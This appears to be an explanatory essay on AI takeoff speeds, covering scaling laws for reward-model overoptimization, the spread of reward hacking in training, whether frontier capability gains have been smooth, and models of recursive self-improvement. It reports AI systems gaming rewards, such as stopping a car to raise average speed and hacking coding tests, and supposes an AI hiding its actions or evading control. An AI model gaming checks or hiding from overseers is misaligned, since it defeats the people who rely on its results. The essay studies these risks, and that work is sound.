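In one simulation, the AI controlled a car joining a motorway. The developers wanted short journeys for everyone but rewarded a high average speed. Suppose 20 cars are driving at 60 miles an hour, and letting one more join would slow every car to 50. If the extra car stops instead, the average across all 21 cars is about 57, even though its passengers never reach their destination. Smaller models let the car join, while larger ones stopped it.

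The sudden change makes sense because stopping is a different strategy from joining. An AI could gradually get better at joining smoothly, then switch as soon as it found that stopping scored higher. Similarly, the AI in the earlier example behaves well until it can hide everything it does. In both cases, a small gain in ability makes a very different strategy the best one.

In other experiments, stronger optimization has smooth effects. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used one AI model as the true judge of answers and trained smaller models to imitate its judgments. They then generated *n* answers to a question, picked the one that an imitation judge liked best, and checked what the true judge thought of it. As *n* increased, the true score rose and then fell. It closely followed the formula

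true score = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

Here *d* measures how far the selection has moved away from the model's usual answers, and equals √(ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*). The numbers *α* and *β* depend on the imitation judge. For example, if *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.3, the results are:

| Answers to choose from | *d* | True score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.66 |
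| 60,000 | 3.2 | 0.16 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The extrapolation is smaller than it sounds, because going from 1,000 to 60,000 answers increases *d* by only about 30%. They also found smooth curves when they trained the model on the imitation judge's scores instead of using the scores to pick from its answers. Making the model that wrote the answers five times as large hardly changed the point at which further optimization became harmful.

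Even this experiment had one threshold, in the amount of training data. Imitation judges of any size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and they began to improve only with more.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and up to 300,000 comparisons, and again found smooth curves. Optimizing harder helps only up to a limit, which rises slowly as the imitation judge gets more data. They compare the process to using unreliable judgments to pick the best of many random draws from a bell curve, as if the basketball scout had to guess people's heights by eye.

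The two sets of results probably differ because the AIs had different kinds of flaws to exploit. In the motorway simulation, one trick raised the score a lot. Gao and colleagues averaged over many questions, and the imitation judges probably had many small flaws instead of one large one. If an AI starts exploiting each flaw at a different point, the average changes smoothly.

### What later work on reward hacking has found

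More recent experiments suggest that cheating can spread rapidly during training without any sudden change in ability. Suppose an AI cheats on 1% of its attempts and is rewarded for it, so that the odds of cheating double every ten steps. It would cheat about 7% of the time after 30 steps and about 56% of the time after 70.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 training runs in which language models learned to write code and could hack the tests by exploiting loopholes. They looked for the first training step at which at least half of a model's attempts were hacks. This step varied a lot between training methods, and even between repeated runs of the same method. Models that hacked more at the start didn't always reach that threshold sooner.

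However, the typical timing was predictable. The researchers built a simulator using ten runs of a 600-million-parameter model, then used it to predict the median timing for a 4-billion-parameter model. Its predictions were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for estimates based on five real runs of the larger model. They also used the simulator to reorder the training problems, which let models train almost twice as long before hacking took over.

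Problem difficulty also matters. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models solved coding problems honestly for a while, then returned to cheating. They returned sooner when the researchers limited how much they could learn from honest solutions. With easier problems, one of the two models never went back to cheating. So whether a model switches strategies can depend on how much reward it gets for honest work.

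The evidence on whether stronger models cheat more is mixed. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that visible hacking appeared only above a certain model size, when models also began to show signs of understanding how the test scored them. But *SpecBench* (2026) found that stronger coding models had smaller gaps between their scores on hidden tests and on visible tests, which they could try to game. Stronger models are better at finding loopholes, but they need them less because they are also better at doing the work properly.

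Training can matter as much as size. The review *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that in one test, the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes 0.6% of the time, while a related model trained further with rewards did so 13.9% of the time. The review warns against inferring a general effect of size from comparisons between models, because the models also differ in their training, instructions and tasks. A change in the tasks can also cause a sudden rise in cheating, as in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) when tasks grew from four steps to five, because the fifth step was the first that the AI couldn't check for itself.

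## Has AI progress at the frontier been smooth?

Progress at the frontier of AI has been fairly smooth since 2023, though it has also sped up. The sudden gains that researchers have measured were equal to months of earlier progress. Chess and Go, which have longer records, each had a jump equal to about five years of earlier progress.

| Possible jump | What improved | Size in earlier progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
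| Chess programs, 2007 | Chess rating | A bit over 5 years |
| AlphaGo, 2015 | Go rating | About 5 years |
| OpenAI's o1, December 2024 | Index of many tests | 2 or 9 months, depending on the trend |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Overall capability | About 4 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Exploiting software flaws | About 7 months |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Unfamiliar puzzle games | Unknown |

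### Chess and Go

The chess jump that AI Impacts identified comes from the ratings of the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which has been playing programs against each other since the 1980s. Around the time of the jump, the association moved from single-core computers to much faster four-core ones. At least part of the jump therefore came from several years of hardware progress entering the ratings all at once.

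AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, is a stronger case. It beat the European Go champion 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 five months later. Earlier programs had needed a head start of about four stones to beat a professional. DeepMind rated the version that beat the European champion about 1,200 points above Crazy Stone, the strongest earlier program in the comparison. One stone of head start is worth roughly 230 points, so AlphaGo was a little over five stones better. Grace's 2013 study of algorithms found that Go programs had been improving by about one stone a year, so this was a jump of about five years' progress.

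About 250 of the 1,200 points came from spreading the program over many computers. Earlier Go programs were also mostly the work of individuals or small teams, so there was little of the competition that usually produces intermediate steps. After the jump, AlphaGo gained another 1,700 points by January 2017, about six times the old yearly rate.

DeepMind's next system, AlphaZero, used one method to master Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. Some people call this a discontinuity in playing several games with the same system. AI Impacts hadn't investigated the claim, but asked whether anyone had been trying hard to build one system that played several games. If hardly anyone had, a jump in this ability would be weak evidence about skills that companies compete to improve.

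### How long a task can AI complete?

The best-known record of recent progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR pays skilled people to do software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and times them. It then has an AI model try each task six times, and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

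METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, not how long the AI can keep working. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

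In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196.5 days since the record began in 2019 (about 3.6-fold growth a year), but every 130.8 days since 2023 (about 7-fold). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year.

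We can measure a jump in the time horizon by counting doublings. If the horizon normally doubles every four months, a model that triples it at once is about 1.6 doublings, or six months, ahead of trend. A ten-year jump, the smallest that AI Impacts counted in its study of other technologies, would take 30 doublings, enough to raise a one-hour horizon to more than 100,000 years. The absence of any ten-year jump in this record therefore gives little reassurance about sudden jumps.

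A better test is whether big increases in training caused jumps equal to several months of progress. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had thought that greatly expanded training on programming tasks might push the horizon to eight hours by August 2025. Greenblatt (2025) reported in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that GPT-5 fell almost two doublings short of that, or about eight months at that year's pace. Several companies had by then trained models at a much larger scale than GPT-4. Progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, but there were no very large jumps.

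### How reliable is the trend?

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. For some of METR's tasks, only a few people succeeded, or nobody did and METR had to estimate how long the task would take. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons and the doubling time with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Such an error would change every model's horizon by the same factor, so it wouldn't create or hide a jump.

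A different problem is that some doublings are easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through the easy range in about 2023 and 2024, so the trend probably exaggerates progress in those years compared with later ones.

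The main limit on the record is the length of the tasks. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the longest task took about 30 hours until the November update. METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable, so the record can't reliably show how far above that level a model is. METR added the warning in May 2026, on the same day as its result for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that many people thought was a jump.

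Cheating also affects results on the longest tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs first scored as successes on tasks of more than eight hours to be illegitimate.

The new tasks go well beyond the old limit, and some require judgment. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, as reported in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That result doesn't show how close the models came to a useful design. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

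Progress on real work may also be slower than progress on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap equals about a year and a half of progress. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted, though four months is a short time to measure a trend. None of these comparisons suggests a sudden jump in real work.

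### A single index for many skills

METR's main record covers only a few kinds of work. To compare models more broadly, the research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, described in Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. A related index that the group built for mathematics shows how to combine tests of different difficulty. It assumes that a model's chance of answering a question correctly is

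σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability exactly matches the difficulty has a 50% chance. This allows researchers to compare models that took different tests, much as one could rank high jumpers who had attempted different heights.

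Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (which write out their reasoning at length before they answer), the record on the main index has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year. Epoch AI puts the rate for models without this kind of reasoning at 6 points a year. For scale, GPT-5 is about 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was released the year before.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight possible growth curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that rises to infinity, by fitting each to early data and checking how well it predicted later models. On the main index, the mathematics index and METR's time horizon (plotted on a logarithmic scale), the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher, and their line was two to three times as steep. Several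 smoothly accelerating curves also did well, so it is unclear from the data whether there was a distinct break.

An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the main index's acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out. Either that date is imprecise or reasoning doesn't fully explain the acceleration. Companies were also giving models more computing power to answer each question and training them more heavily by trial and error.

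Whether the arrival of reasoning models counts as a jump depends on the trend used for comparison. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, about 6 points above o1-mini, which had come out three months earlier. At 6 points a year, ordinary progress would have added 1.6 of those points in that time and taken another nine months to add the rest, so o1 was about nine months ahead of the trend. At 14 points a year, it was about two months ahead. Even the nine-month lead is doubtful, because both scores are uncertain by a few points and o1-mini was designed to be a small model.

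Reasoning models are nevertheless the best recent candidate for a jump across many skills at once. But Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems where models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. The three measures on which progress did accelerate focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so companies can easily train models by trial and error.

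A composite index can also hide a jump in one skill. Suppose an index is the plain average of 40 test scores, and a new model raises the score on one test from 10% to 90% while the others stay the same. The index rises by only 2 percentage points, even if that test measures a dangerous skill, such as the ability to break into power stations.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview may have been a jump in that kind of skill. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI concluded that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of trend. The practical gain in finding flaws, which is a different skill, was less clear.

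Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that the number of newly disclosed software flaws then rose sharply. This could mean the model was better at finding flaws than the earlier evidence showed. But Anthropic had given many organisations access at about the same time so that they could search their own software, and a sudden increase in searching would produce more discoveries even if the model's skill had not jumped.

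Across all skills, the jump was probably smaller. Todd estimated that Mythos represented perhaps six months of progress in two months, which would put it four months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.6, released a couple of months earlier, had also impressed people, but its time horizon of about 12 hours was within the error bars of METR's trend.

Seven months is tiny compared with the jumps from the first nuclear weapons or the transatlantic telegraph, but it could determine whether people defending computer networks fix a flaw before or after attackers have a tool to exploit it.

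### ARC-AGI-3 and mathematics

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the best AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). It scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

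This is a very large change in eight months, but we can't convert it into years of earlier progress, because a new test has no earlier trend. As with all-or-nothing scoring, we also can't tell much from scores near zero about whether models were getting closer to success. A score can also jump without a change in the model, as when the adapted setup added almost 30 percentage points to the same model's score.

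That same month, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026). When two companies reach similar scores at about the same time, it's unlikely that one of them made a secret breakthrough. A method that spread quickly between companies could still have caused a jump in both.

The best measured trend in mathematics is Epoch AI's mathematics index, which combines school competition problems with much harder research-level ones. Its data run to April 2026 and show the same acceleration with reasoning models as the main index. Counting the open problems that AI solves would be a poor substitute, because even steady improvement could produce a sudden run of successes once AI became good enough to solve problems that nobody had solved before.

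### Jumps in release, not ability

Companies improve their models continuously but release them only at intervals. If a company's best model improves by 14 points a year, the public sees steps of about 2 points when the company releases a new model every two months, but a single jump of 14 points when it releases one a year.

The timing of releases can make trends misleading, as well as single releases. GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index for longer than any other model, so whatever finally beat it was likely to look like a break from stagnation. More frequent releases lead to more frequent records, which can look like acceleration. Epoch AI allowed for this by drawing a straight line between each record and the next, and its main findings didn't change.

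Gaps in testing have a similar effect. In August 2026, METR's list still had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Leaving out such models can make the next measured model look like a larger step than it was.

The difference between ability and release matters most for Mythos. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) used an internal version of Epoch AI's index that includes unreleased models. It found that capability had risen about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). The uncertainty is wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

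Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with unreleased models included, progress continued after Mythos at about 1.9 times the old rate. This rules out a single step at Mythos with the same rate of progress before and after, an explanation that the public models alone would allow. The apparent jump was therefore at least partly the start of faster progress. That is more worrying than a single jump of the same size, because the gap between the new trend and the old one keeps growing.

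### What a smooth record can't show

The record gives some support to the third step of the argument from degrees, which assumes that developers will build the intermediate systems. So far they have, usually every few months, because customers pay for each improvement. The record is also evidence against the idea that general intelligence would appear suddenly once models became large enough, although nobody can rule this out for larger models.

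It is much weaker evidence about the FOOM point, because someone who believes in one can also expect smooth progress until AI reaches it.

Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a sharp FOOM point exists. Suppose also that we had an 80% chance of seeing a record of AI progress this smooth if the point exists, and a 95% chance if it doesn't. The record should then lower your estimate only from 20% to about 17%.

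A change in the speed of progress would be more informative. If self-improvement grows from weak to strong, as Christiano expects, AI should start to speed up its own development long before it can do without human researchers. METR's report suggests that this has begun, and attributes most of the continuing acceleration at Anthropic to AI's own work. The gradual view predicts this, but there could still be a threshold ahead, because a feedback loop can add a lot of speed while still being too weak to sustain itself.

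Data is also scarcest on the abilities that self-improvement probably needs most. An AI that took over AI research would have to not only write code but also choose good research directions and recognize which results matter. METR has only just started to test this sort of judgment, so there is no long trend to extrapolate.

Ord warns that faster progress could make each release a larger jump, even if ability keeps rising smoothly. If a company releases a model every six months and progress becomes four times as fast, each new model will contain two years' worth of progress at the old rate. METR typically needs at least one or two weeks to measure a model, so a takeoff lasting only days could end before METR had measured the first model involved.

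## Does a jump occur when AI starts to improve AI?

AI capability probably won't jump just because AI becomes able to drive its own improvement. Crossing the threshold for this feedback loop matters a great deal in the long run but changes very little at first. A jump would require something else to change abruptly at the same time, such as the share of research that AI can do or the time each round of improvement takes.

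### Why a feedback loop has its own threshold

According to the FOOM-point objection, self-improvement could start to sustain itself even if every new AI were only slightly better than the last. Each batch of improvements would lead to a smaller batch in a weak AI but a larger one in a slightly stronger AI, even though no ability had jumped.

Yudkowsky adds that people have no experience of such a loop. We can't read our own source code, change it and test the result on a copy of ourselves.

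In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky explains the threshold using the Chicago reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in 1942. A neutron that hits a uranium atom can split it and release more neutrons. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in the current one. Adding bricks raised *k*, because each neutron had more chances to hit an atom before it escaped.

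Suppose two piles differ by so few bricks that *k* is 0.98 in one and 1.02 in the other. For each neutron at the start, the number later on is:

| Generations | *k* = 0.98 | *k* = 1.02 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 7.2 |
| 1,000 | About 2 billionths | About 400 million |

The two piles are hard to tell apart after one generation, but after a thousand, one reaction has died out and the other is enormous. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares stress that the neutrons in the growing reaction are no different from those in the other; there are just slightly more of them in each generation.

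### Delayed neutrons and faster loops

Fermi's pile reached a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes until he shut it down 28 minutes later. The reaction grew that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons were delayed. Fragments of split atoms released these, typically seconds after the split, while the rest (the prompt neutrons) came almost immediately. The prompt neutrons alone had a *k* of only 0.9946, so the reaction couldn't grow until the delayed ones arrived.

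At a *k* of 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,160 generations. Each doubling took two minutes, so the average generation lasted about a tenth of a second. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached the same *k*, each generation would have taken less than a ten-thousandth of a second, and the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second. The 14 doublings that took Fermi 28 minutes would have taken less than two seconds.

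The pile therefore had a more dangerous threshold at a *k* of about 1.006, where the prompt neutrons could sustain the reaction by themselves. At 1.007, the reaction would have doubled about every 0.06 seconds. Raising *k* by less than 1% would have made it grow roughly 2,000 times as fast, because the delayed neutrons would no longer have limited its growth.

AI starting to improve AI is the part of the comparison that most resembles a jump. AI research also has slow and fast loops. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can put better software back into research almost immediately, while better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. Each round of improvement might take three years if AI needed new chips to keep improving, but only weeks if software alone became enough.

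Yudkowsky describes three scenarios. With *k* below 1, self-improvement dies out. With *k* slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the growth of the world economy, a view he attributes to Hanson. In the third, explosive scenario, the fast loops alone have a *k* well above 1, and an AI rewrites its own software without waiting for new factories.

A loop has to be both fast and strong to cause the kind of change that Fermi avoided, and Ord doubts that the fastest loops are strong enough. An AI can redesign its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and organises its work, in seconds. But if the model inside the scaffold never changes, the AI will probably soon run out of useful redesigns.

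Yudkowsky says he doesn't mean the pile as an argument by analogy, and AI differs from it in important ways. Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate which layer of bricks would take the pile past the threshold, but nobody can calculate a comparable threshold for AI. An AI might also look for ways around an obstacle, whereas a pile doesn't work against its control rods.

The comparison also treats *k* as constant, but in AI research it could rise or fall as AI improves. In Yudkowsky's fizzle scenario, an AI needs exponentially more thinking for each further gain of the same size. If the gain is the base-ten logarithm of the work, 1,000 units of work produce a gain of 3. Adding those 3 units to the work raises the next gain only to 3.0013. So we need a model that includes both AI's improving research ability and the growing difficulty of the research.

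### When growth speeds up

The usual model comes from the economics of innovation. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, measured by how much research AI can do on a fixed set of computers, and let *E* be the amount of research labour. In the version that Chan and colleagues use,

speed of progress = *E*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>1−β</sup>

λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is lower, the speedup is smaller because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, the same team improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total.

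We can find out whether growth speeds up in three steps:

1. Divide the speed of progress by *A* to get the percentage growth rate, which is *E*<sup>λ</sup> / *A*<sup>β</sup>.
2. Suppose AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers, so *E* grows in proportion to *A*.
3. Replace *E* with *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*<sup>λ</sup> / *A*<sup>β</sup>, or *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>.

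Growth therefore speeds up if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if the returns to research effort, *r* = λ/β, are above 1. For example, if λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, *r* is 1.6 and each doubling of the software raises its growth rate by 23%. If β is 1 instead, *r* is 0.8 and each doubling lowers the growth rate by 13%.

If research effort keeps growing at a steady rate, software eventually grows *r* times as fast. So *r* is also the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and researchers can estimate it before AI does all the research.

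The second step is the weakest. It holds for software that runs the same AI with less compute, but software can also make an AI more intelligent. Chan and colleagues assume such gains are equivalent to having proportionally more researchers, which they admit is questionable. Even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the model with AI researchers who each write one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. The same computers can then run two researchers, then four after the next doubling, and so on. The result depends on how fast the number of papers needed for each doubling rises.

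| Papers needed for each doubling | Months for each doubling | *r* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 6, 18, 54 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8 | 0.63 |
| 2, 4, 8, 16 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8 | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | 1.7 |

Ideas get harder to find in all three rows. But in the last row, the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty, so progress accelerates. If this continued without limit, efficiency would reach infinity after eight months.

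As with *k*, whether *r* is just above or just below the threshold makes little difference at first. Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a month. After three months, software has doubled 2.9 times if *r* is 0.95 and 3.1 times if *r* is 1.05. The totals are about 10 and 15 after a year, and about 21 and 111 after two and a half years.

### Bostrom's version

Bostrom expresses the same idea by saying that an AI's intelligence increases at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance. He uses "optimization power" to mean the skilled effort that goes into improving the AI, not the measure in bits. Recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. Optimization power corresponds to *E*<sup>λ</sup> in the growth model, and recalcitrance corresponds to *A*<sup>β</sup>.

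*Superintelligence 6*, a summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, describes a crossover point at which much of the optimization power comes from the AI itself. The AI's larger share doesn't in itself produce a jump. Suppose human researchers supply 10 units of effort, and an AI supplies 1 unit for each level it has reached. The total is 19 at level 9, 20 at level 10, and 21 at level 11. The AI contributes more than the humans from level 11 on, but the total still rises by 1 with each level.

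Bostrom expects optimization power, the effort put into improving AI, to rise during the takeoff, partly because human-level AI will attract more investment. He also thinks recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving AI, will probably fall. The economists' model instead assumes that improvements get harder to find as software gets better. The two views differ on how quickly AI would accelerate. Falling recalcitrance would make a fast takeoff more likely without making it discontinuous.

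### Real loops take time

The growth equation assumes that each improvement helps with the next one immediately. Ord points out that real feedback loops work in steps. When a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, for instance, the volume rises about every tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to reach the microphone. In AI research, a step can take months or years.

Modelling growth in steps instead of continuously greatly changes the most extreme predictions. Suppose an AI starts at level 1 and improves at a yearly rate equal to the square of its level. If the improvement is continuous, the level reaches infinity after one year. If each AI instead takes a year to build a successor, whose level equals its own level plus the square of that level, the levels after one to five years are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This growth is extremely fast, but the level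 remains finite after any number of years.

Ord proves that a stepwise process can reach infinity by a finite date only if it meets two conditions. Infinitely many rounds must fit into a finite time, which requires the length of each round to shrink towards zero fast enough. The gains must also add up without limit, though each one can be small. If every round took half as long as the last, a gain of 1 per round would be enough.

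His clearest example comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined in 1985 that AIs would take over the job of making computers faster. Each time computers doubled in speed, the AIs would also think twice as fast, so the next doubling would take half as long. If the first doubling took 24 months, the next ones would take 12, 6, 3 and so on. These times add up to 48 months, by which point computers would be infinitely fast.

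Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, perhaps because factories need that long to make new chips.

| Months since the start | Speed without a floor | Speed with a one-month floor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 | 2 | 2 |
| 36 | 4 | 4 |
| 42 | 8 | 8 |
| 45 | 16 | 16 |
| 48 | Infinite | 64 |
| 60 | – | About 262,000 |

The two versions are identical for almost four years. When computers without the floor would become infinitely fast, computers with it are only 64 times as fast as at the start. Their speed then doubles every month, so it still grows about 4,000-fold each year.

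Generation time also has to fall quickly enough. The roboticist Hans Moravec found that it doesn't have to halve each time. If successive generations take 24 months divided by 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, infinitely many fit into about 40 months. If they take 24 months divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the total time grows without limit, even though each generation is shorter than the last.

Ord expects such a floor. He describes a plausible explosion in which growth accelerates while AI shortens each round, becomes a very fast exponential once the rounds can't get any shorter, and finally levels off as AI approaches some limit on its ability.

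Training is the most obvious source of a floor, since it can take three months or more for a leading model. Forethought argues that this would probably delay a software intelligence explosion rather than prevent it. If better algorithms made training 30 times as efficient, developers could make the next run a third as long and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more powerful model. Such gains could make training many times shorter, but it doesn't follow that training time can approach zero. Developers also have to trade off shorter runs against better models.

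Ord's result makes it harder to tell whether an explosion has begun. Unless we know what form the process will take, we can't tell from measurements over a limited period whether accelerating growth will later slow down or slow growth will speed up. The measurements are still some evidence, particularly if they show how quickly the generation time is falling.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano argues that a weaker AI will improve itself more slowly, in reply to the objection that capability will jump at a "FOOM point", where AI becomes able to improve itself rapidly. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* discusses a similar forecast, in which early AIs speed up AI research a little and later ones speed it up many times over. The shift to AI improving AI would therefore be spread over many systems.

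Yudkowsky answers that the weaker AI might come only a few days earlier. Humans went from mediocre at improving their own thinking to able to build AI in about 10,000 years, which is an instant by evolutionary standards. He also points out that a chain reaction behaves very differently at a *k* of 0.999 than at a *k* of 1.001.

Fermi's pile gives each of them some support. Some neutrons always come from outside the chain reaction, just as human researchers would continue to contribute ideas. If one outside neutron arrives in every generation, a pile with *k* below 1 settles at 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons, which is 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. The pile multiplies the outside neutrons many times over before it can sustain itself, which is the sort of warning Christiano expects.

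However, the closer *k* is to 1, the longer the pile takes to settle. At a *k* of 0.99, it needs about 70 generations to get halfway to its final level. If each generation of AI took three months, that would be more than 17 years, and *k* could easily pass 1 before most of the effect appeared. After ten generations, a pile that began empty would have about 9 neutrons if *k* were 0.98 and 11 if it were 1.02. An observer would see a lot of amplification in both cases, but couldn't easily tell which pile would keep growing.

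### What happens as AI does more of the research?

A simple way to test Christiano's reply is to calculate how much research speeds up when AI does only part of it. Suppose a project takes a team 100 days, and AI can do 90 days' worth of the work almost instantly. The team still needs 10 days for the rest, so the project goes ten times as fast. In general,

speed-up = 1 / (1 − share automated)

| Share of work automated | Speed-up | Time to make a year's progress |
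| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1 | 1 year |
| 50% | 2 | 6 months |
| 90% | 10 | About 5 weeks |
| 99% | 100 | About 4 days |

Research speeds up considerably before AI can do all of it, which supports Christiano's view that takeoff will be gradual. By the time AI can replace the last human researcher, progress should already be very fast. Progress would jump from today's speed to an explosion only if AI also jumped from doing little of the research to doing nearly all of it.

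The formula is a special case of the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). The formula assumes that extra work on one task can't make up for too little work on another. Tadepalli's main estimates allow for some substitution, which raises the maximum speed-up to about 6 times at 50% automation and 370 times at 90%. For example, if extra tests can partly make up for a shortage of good ideas, research can accelerate earlier than the formula predicts.

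But these figures assume that AI labour is unlimited. If a company's computers can do nine times the work of its researchers, the people and the AI together can do at most ten times the original work. In Tadepalli's model, the company reaches this limit when AI can do 90% of the tasks. Going from 90% to full automation would then add nothing at first, because the computers would only spread the same amount of work over more tasks.

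### How quickly could the last part go?

A smooth speed-up can still be very quick near the end. Suppose human researchers alone would automate one more percentage point of their work each month. If AI speeds them up according to the simple formula, they automate 50% of their work after about three years and 90% a year after that. Getting from 90% to 99% then takes 15 days, and the last 1% takes less than four hours.

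This smooth curve would become a jump if each new AI took some minimum time to build. When AI does 90% of the work, research goes ten times as fast, so the company makes ten percentage points of progress in a month. If it needs a month to build each new AI, one AI could do 90% of the work and the next could do all of it.

This example assumes that the last tasks are no harder to automate than the first. Suppose instead that each halving of the remaining human work takes the same amount of research, which would take people 24 months without AI. At 90% automation, a month of research at ten times the normal speed would reduce the human share from 10% to about 7.5%, so the next AI would be an ordinary improvement. Starting from no automation, if we update the speed only after each halving, the halvings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, as in Solomonoff's example.

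Christiano's reply depends partly on how hard the last tasks are to automate. Tasks that require judgment could be much harder than writing code. Chan and colleagues say there is no good data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much they would slow research down. Hard tasks would make the transition more gradual, unless most of them were hard because AI lacked the same ability. Then a single advance could automate those tasks together, just as a small increase in range suddenly made aeroplanes the fastest way across the Atlantic.

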